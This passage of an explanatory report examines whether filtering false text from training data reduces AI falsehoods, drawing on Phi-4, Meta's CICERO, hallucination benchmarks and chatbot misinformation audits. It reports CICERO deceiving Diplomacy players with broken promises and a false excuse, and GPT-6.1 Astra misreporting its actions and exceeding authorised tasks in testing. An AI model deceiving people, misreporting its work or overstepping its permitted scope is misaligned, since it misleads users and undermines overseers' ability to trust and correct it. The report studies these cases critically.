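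*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that its combined reward improved calibration, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. *RL-ARC* builds on the same reward and aims to improve calibration without substantially sacrificing accuracy, which suggests that it can be difficult to achieve both.

A calibrated model still gives false answers. In the table, the 40% guess is wrong more often than right, but it still gets a higher combined reward than "I don't know". The improvement is that the model states its doubt, which helps only if someone acts on it, such as a developer who hides answers below some level of confidence or a reader who checks them.

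These rewards also require a reliable way to decide which answers are right. If the answer key contains mistakes, as the WMDP key seems to, the model learns to be confident in those mistakes. Removing false entries from the key would make the reward more accurate. Many questions that customers and voters ask have no answer key, so the developer has to rely on people's judgments, which the model can learn to exploit.

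## Evidence from released systems

The experiments in earlier sections mostly changed one part of a model's training at a time. Released systems can't be compared as cleanly, because developers rarely disclose their training data and none seems to have released the same system trained with and without its false text. If one chatbot makes fewer false statements than another, the cause could be its data, its size, its later training or its access to web search. Tests can still measure how often these systems are wrong, and a few developers have published enough detail to connect a system's errors with its data.

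### Phi-4, a model trained on selected and generated text

Microsoft's developers put unusual effort into choosing the training text for the Phi models. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text generated by language models made up 40% of those tokens. Another 15% came from web pages that a model had rewritten, 15% from filtered web pages, 20% from code, and 10% from sources such as books and academic papers.

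Some of this work aimed to improve accuracy. The team collected millions of questions from the web, many of them without an accurate answer, then generated new answers and chose among them by majority vote. The team also ran generated code to check that it worked. It chose web pages with classifiers trained on about a million quality ratings by a language model. A majority vote removes careless errors, but if the model that writes the answers has learned a misconception, most of its answers will repeat it.

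Phi-4 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from the same year, on competition mathematics (80.4 against 74.6) and on graduate-level science questions (56.1 against 50.6). But it scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o and 7.6 for Phi-3, the previous Phi model of the same size.

Abdin and colleagues also trained two experimental models without any ordinary web pages. The table shows the scores of these models and of Phi-4 after pretraining, in points above or below Phi-3. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and MMLU tests academic knowledge.

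| Training text | TriviaQA | MMLU | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | −14.8 | +0.8 | +4.9 | +12.1 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | −7.7 | +0.3 | +8.1 | +13.3 |
| Phi-4's final mixture | −0.7 | +3.0 | +8.9 | +7.8 |

The models trained only on synthetic text also hallucinated more, according to Abdin and colleagues. In shorter test runs, filtered web pages were the one ingredient that clearly improved TriviaQA scores, probably because they mention many facts that generated exercises and discussions leave out. The team therefore kept them in the final mixture. Rewriting the pages recovered only about half of the loss, which suggests that Musk's plan to have a model rewrite the whole corpus could also lose facts. But nobody counted the false statements in these mixtures, so the comparison can't show whether removing them would outweigh the harm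 from losing facts.

Training the model to abstain may explain part of Phi-4's low SimpleQA score. After pretraining, Phi-4 scored almost the same as Phi-3 on TriviaQA. Its developers then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, about 4% of which were meant to improve safety or reduce hallucinations. Abstaining more often can lower a score that mainly counts right answers. The SimpleQA score alone doesn't distinguish questions Phi-4 got wrong from those it declined to answer.

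### CICERO and the "truthful" training data

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and they are free to break their promises. In 2022, Meta entered a program called CICERO in 40 online games without telling the other players that it was a program. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

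CICERO's developers trained part of it on a "truthful" subset of human Diplomacy games, but the part that writes its messages learned from the unfiltered data. CICERO therefore doesn't test the effect of removing lies from training data. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the team fine-tuned the message-writing model on all but 20,563 of the 12.9 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 games. Those messages included the players' lies. Vice quotes Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked with the team, as saying that the model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data".

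The team used the truthful subset to train a separate "intent model", which reads a conversation and predicts what moves the players will make. To find the lies, they estimated how likely a player was to complain at the start of the next turn, with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The lie score for a turn was

L = max over i, j of Σ P(m from i to j | s, D),

where the sum runs over a list of such complaints m. The state of the board at the start of the next turn is s, and D is the conversation during the turn being scored. The score is the total for whichever pair of players i and j makes a complaint most likely. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This method would miss a lie that the victim was unlikely to mention.

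The filter was meant to help label messages correctly. If a player promised to support an ally and then attacked, a label based on the player's actual moves would teach the message-writing model to promise support when CICERO was about to attack. The intent model instead labelled such a message with the moves it promised. The message-writing model learned to write messages that matched these labels, and during a game a planning program gave it the moves CICERO was about to make. The model could therefore still learn how to word a promise from a human lie, and use that wording when CICERO's planned moves matched the promise.

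Two expert players on the CICERO team judged messages written in 126 game situations. They found 93% of the messages consistent with CICERO's plan when the language model received the plan, compared with 83% when it didn't. CICERO also had a filter for messages that didn't fit its plan, but in a test it caught only 65% of the messages it should have.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) describe several deceptive episodes they found in the game records. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England was convinced. It also agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. On another occasion, a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been,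 it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

CICERO's design helps explain how this could happen. The planning program chose CICERO's moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the message-writing model received moves from a model that imitated human players, so promises about those turns had little connection with what CICERO would do. CICERO also recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message. It could therefore make a promise that matched its plan and break it a few minutes later. The excuse about the girlfriend involved no moves, so the plan didn't constrain it. A human player could have written the same excuse truthfully, and a filter for lies would have had no reason to remove it from the training data.

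One of CICERO's filters may even have encouraged deception. It rejected messages that lowered CICERO's expected result, such as those revealing an attack to its target, which made CICERO more likely to hide its attacks.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Park and colleagues dispute this description and quote a Meta researcher's claim that CICERO would never intentionally backstab its allies. The two groups disagree partly about what honesty requires. Meta's team tried to make each message match CICERO's current plan, whereas Park and colleagues also count broken promises as dishonest. The promise to England is the best evidence that CICERO lied, because CICERO made it after agreeing on the attack. Confirming the lie would require knowing which moves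 CICERO had planned when it wrote to England.

CICERO shows that a developer can reduce lying without removing lies from the training text, and that the remaining deception can come from parts of a system that a text filter doesn't affect. It can't show what happens when a model learns to write only from truthful messages.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Developers of current chatbots disclose much less, so the best available evidence is how often the chatbots answer wrongly. The company Artificial Analysis publishes results from a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer taken from an authoritative source. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident.

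Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain the scoring. Another language model sorts the answers into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. Two of the published measures are

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The index subtracts a point for every error, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it failed to answer correctly, not out of all the questions it answered. It counts every type of false answer, including any copied from the training data.

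The following figures are either published results or calculated from them, so some may be off by a point or two. The words in brackets are reasoning settings.

| Model | Tested | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
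| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 10% more of the questions because it guessed more often. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown this difference.

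The leading models gave fewer wrong answers in 2026 mainly because they answered more questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index in September 2026, at 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. But when Fable 5.1 couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one almost three times out of four, despite the instruction to answer only if confident. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, giving a wrong answer only 1% of the time when it didn't know the right one.

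These questions are much harder than most questions people ask chatbots, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. The test also doesn't show where an error came from. But many of the questions ask for a specific date, number or name that only an expert would know, and few web pages are likely to contain the same wrong answer a model gives. So most of the errors are probably hallucinations, which removing false text would not prevent.

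### False news claims and web search

Repeating false claims from the news is closer to copying. NewsGuard, a company that catalogues such claims, regularly asks leading chatbots about them. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard text reproduced in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

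The fall in refusals could account for about half of the increase. In 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated false claims on 18% of all questions, or 26% of those they answered. If they had answered every question and repeated false claims at the same rate, the overall figure would have been 26% instead of 18%. The rest of the increase must have another cause, unless the questions they declined were especially difficult.

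One possible cause is web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had given the chatbots web access since the previous year's test, which made them more accurate on some questions but also led them to spread more misinformation. Error rates varied widely between chatbots. The Decoder gives rates of 10% for Claude and about 17% for Gemini. Perplexity, which answers questions using web searches, had rejected every false claim in 2024 but repeated almost half in 2025.

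NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a lower rate in a later audit. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots improved, because the audit used only ten claims, and some false claims are easier to recognise than others.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Two NewsGuard researchers worked with NPR on 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The summaries that some search engines generate above their results seemed to warrant more caution. Neither NPR nor NewsGuard tests a random sample of what people ask, so their results can't show how often a chatbot misinforms users overall.

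The false stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. A model whose training data ended before they appeared can't have learned them from that data, and filtering the data couldn't have removed them. If such a model repeats one of the stories, it must have got the claim from a search result or the question, or invented it.

People who spread propaganda can also take advantage of web search. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard has documented Russian networks that target AI models, and NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used generative AI to publish more articles. A developer could limit the effect by excluding unreliable sites from the search results or training the model to compare sources. A model trained on no false text would still need one of these protections.

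### Deception reported by developers

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in testing. In some tests, it didn't accurately report its actions. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

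A model can't copy a false report about its own actions from a web page, because no page describes what the model did during that task. The report would be a lie if, while writing it, the model still represented what it had done, and a hallucination if it had lost track. The published accounts of the tests don't show which it was, and they give no rates. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in ordinary use.

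Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had nonetheless become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to train a model to persist through obstacles without exceeding its permitted scope. If the training also rewarded reports that sounded successful, it could have encouraged false ones, as happened with the booking assistant that hid its failures. OpenAI hadn't yet identified the cause when it cancelled the release.

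According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. The plan doesn't involve a new pretraining corpus, so OpenAI seems to think it can correct the false reports in later training, but it still has to show that this works.
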